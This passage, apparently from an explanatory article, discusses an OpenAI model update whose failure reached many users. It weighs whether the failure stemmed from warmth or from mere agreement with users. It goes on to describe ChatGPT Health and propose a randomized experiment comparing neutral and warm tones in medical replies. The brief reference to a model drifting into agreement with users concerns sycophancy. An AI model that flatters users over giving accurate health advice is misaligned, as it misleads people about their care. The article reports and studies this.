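The episode shows that this kind of failure can reach a huge number of users. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the update combined several changes, including some to the model's memory and to how recent its training data were, and OpenAI thought that these might have caused the problem together. OpenAI's account also gives no figures for medical accuracy before and after the update, so readers cannot tell from it how much worse the model's health advice became, or whether the cause was warmth or only agreement.

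### Consumer health chatbots

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a section of ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records. The company said doctors had advised it on how urgently the chatbot should send people to a clinician and on how to explain things clearly without oversimplifying. The first is a matter of medical content and the second mostly of delivery.

OpenAI's published health tests still do not score empathy, so outsiders can track how ChatGPT's medical scores change from one model to the next but cannot tell whether its replies also became kinder or colder.

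Companies with this many users could easily run the missing experiment by randomly assigning users a neutral or warm tone while keeping the model and medical references the same. They could have the replies graded and also ask users a few days later whether they had sought the care the chatbot advised.
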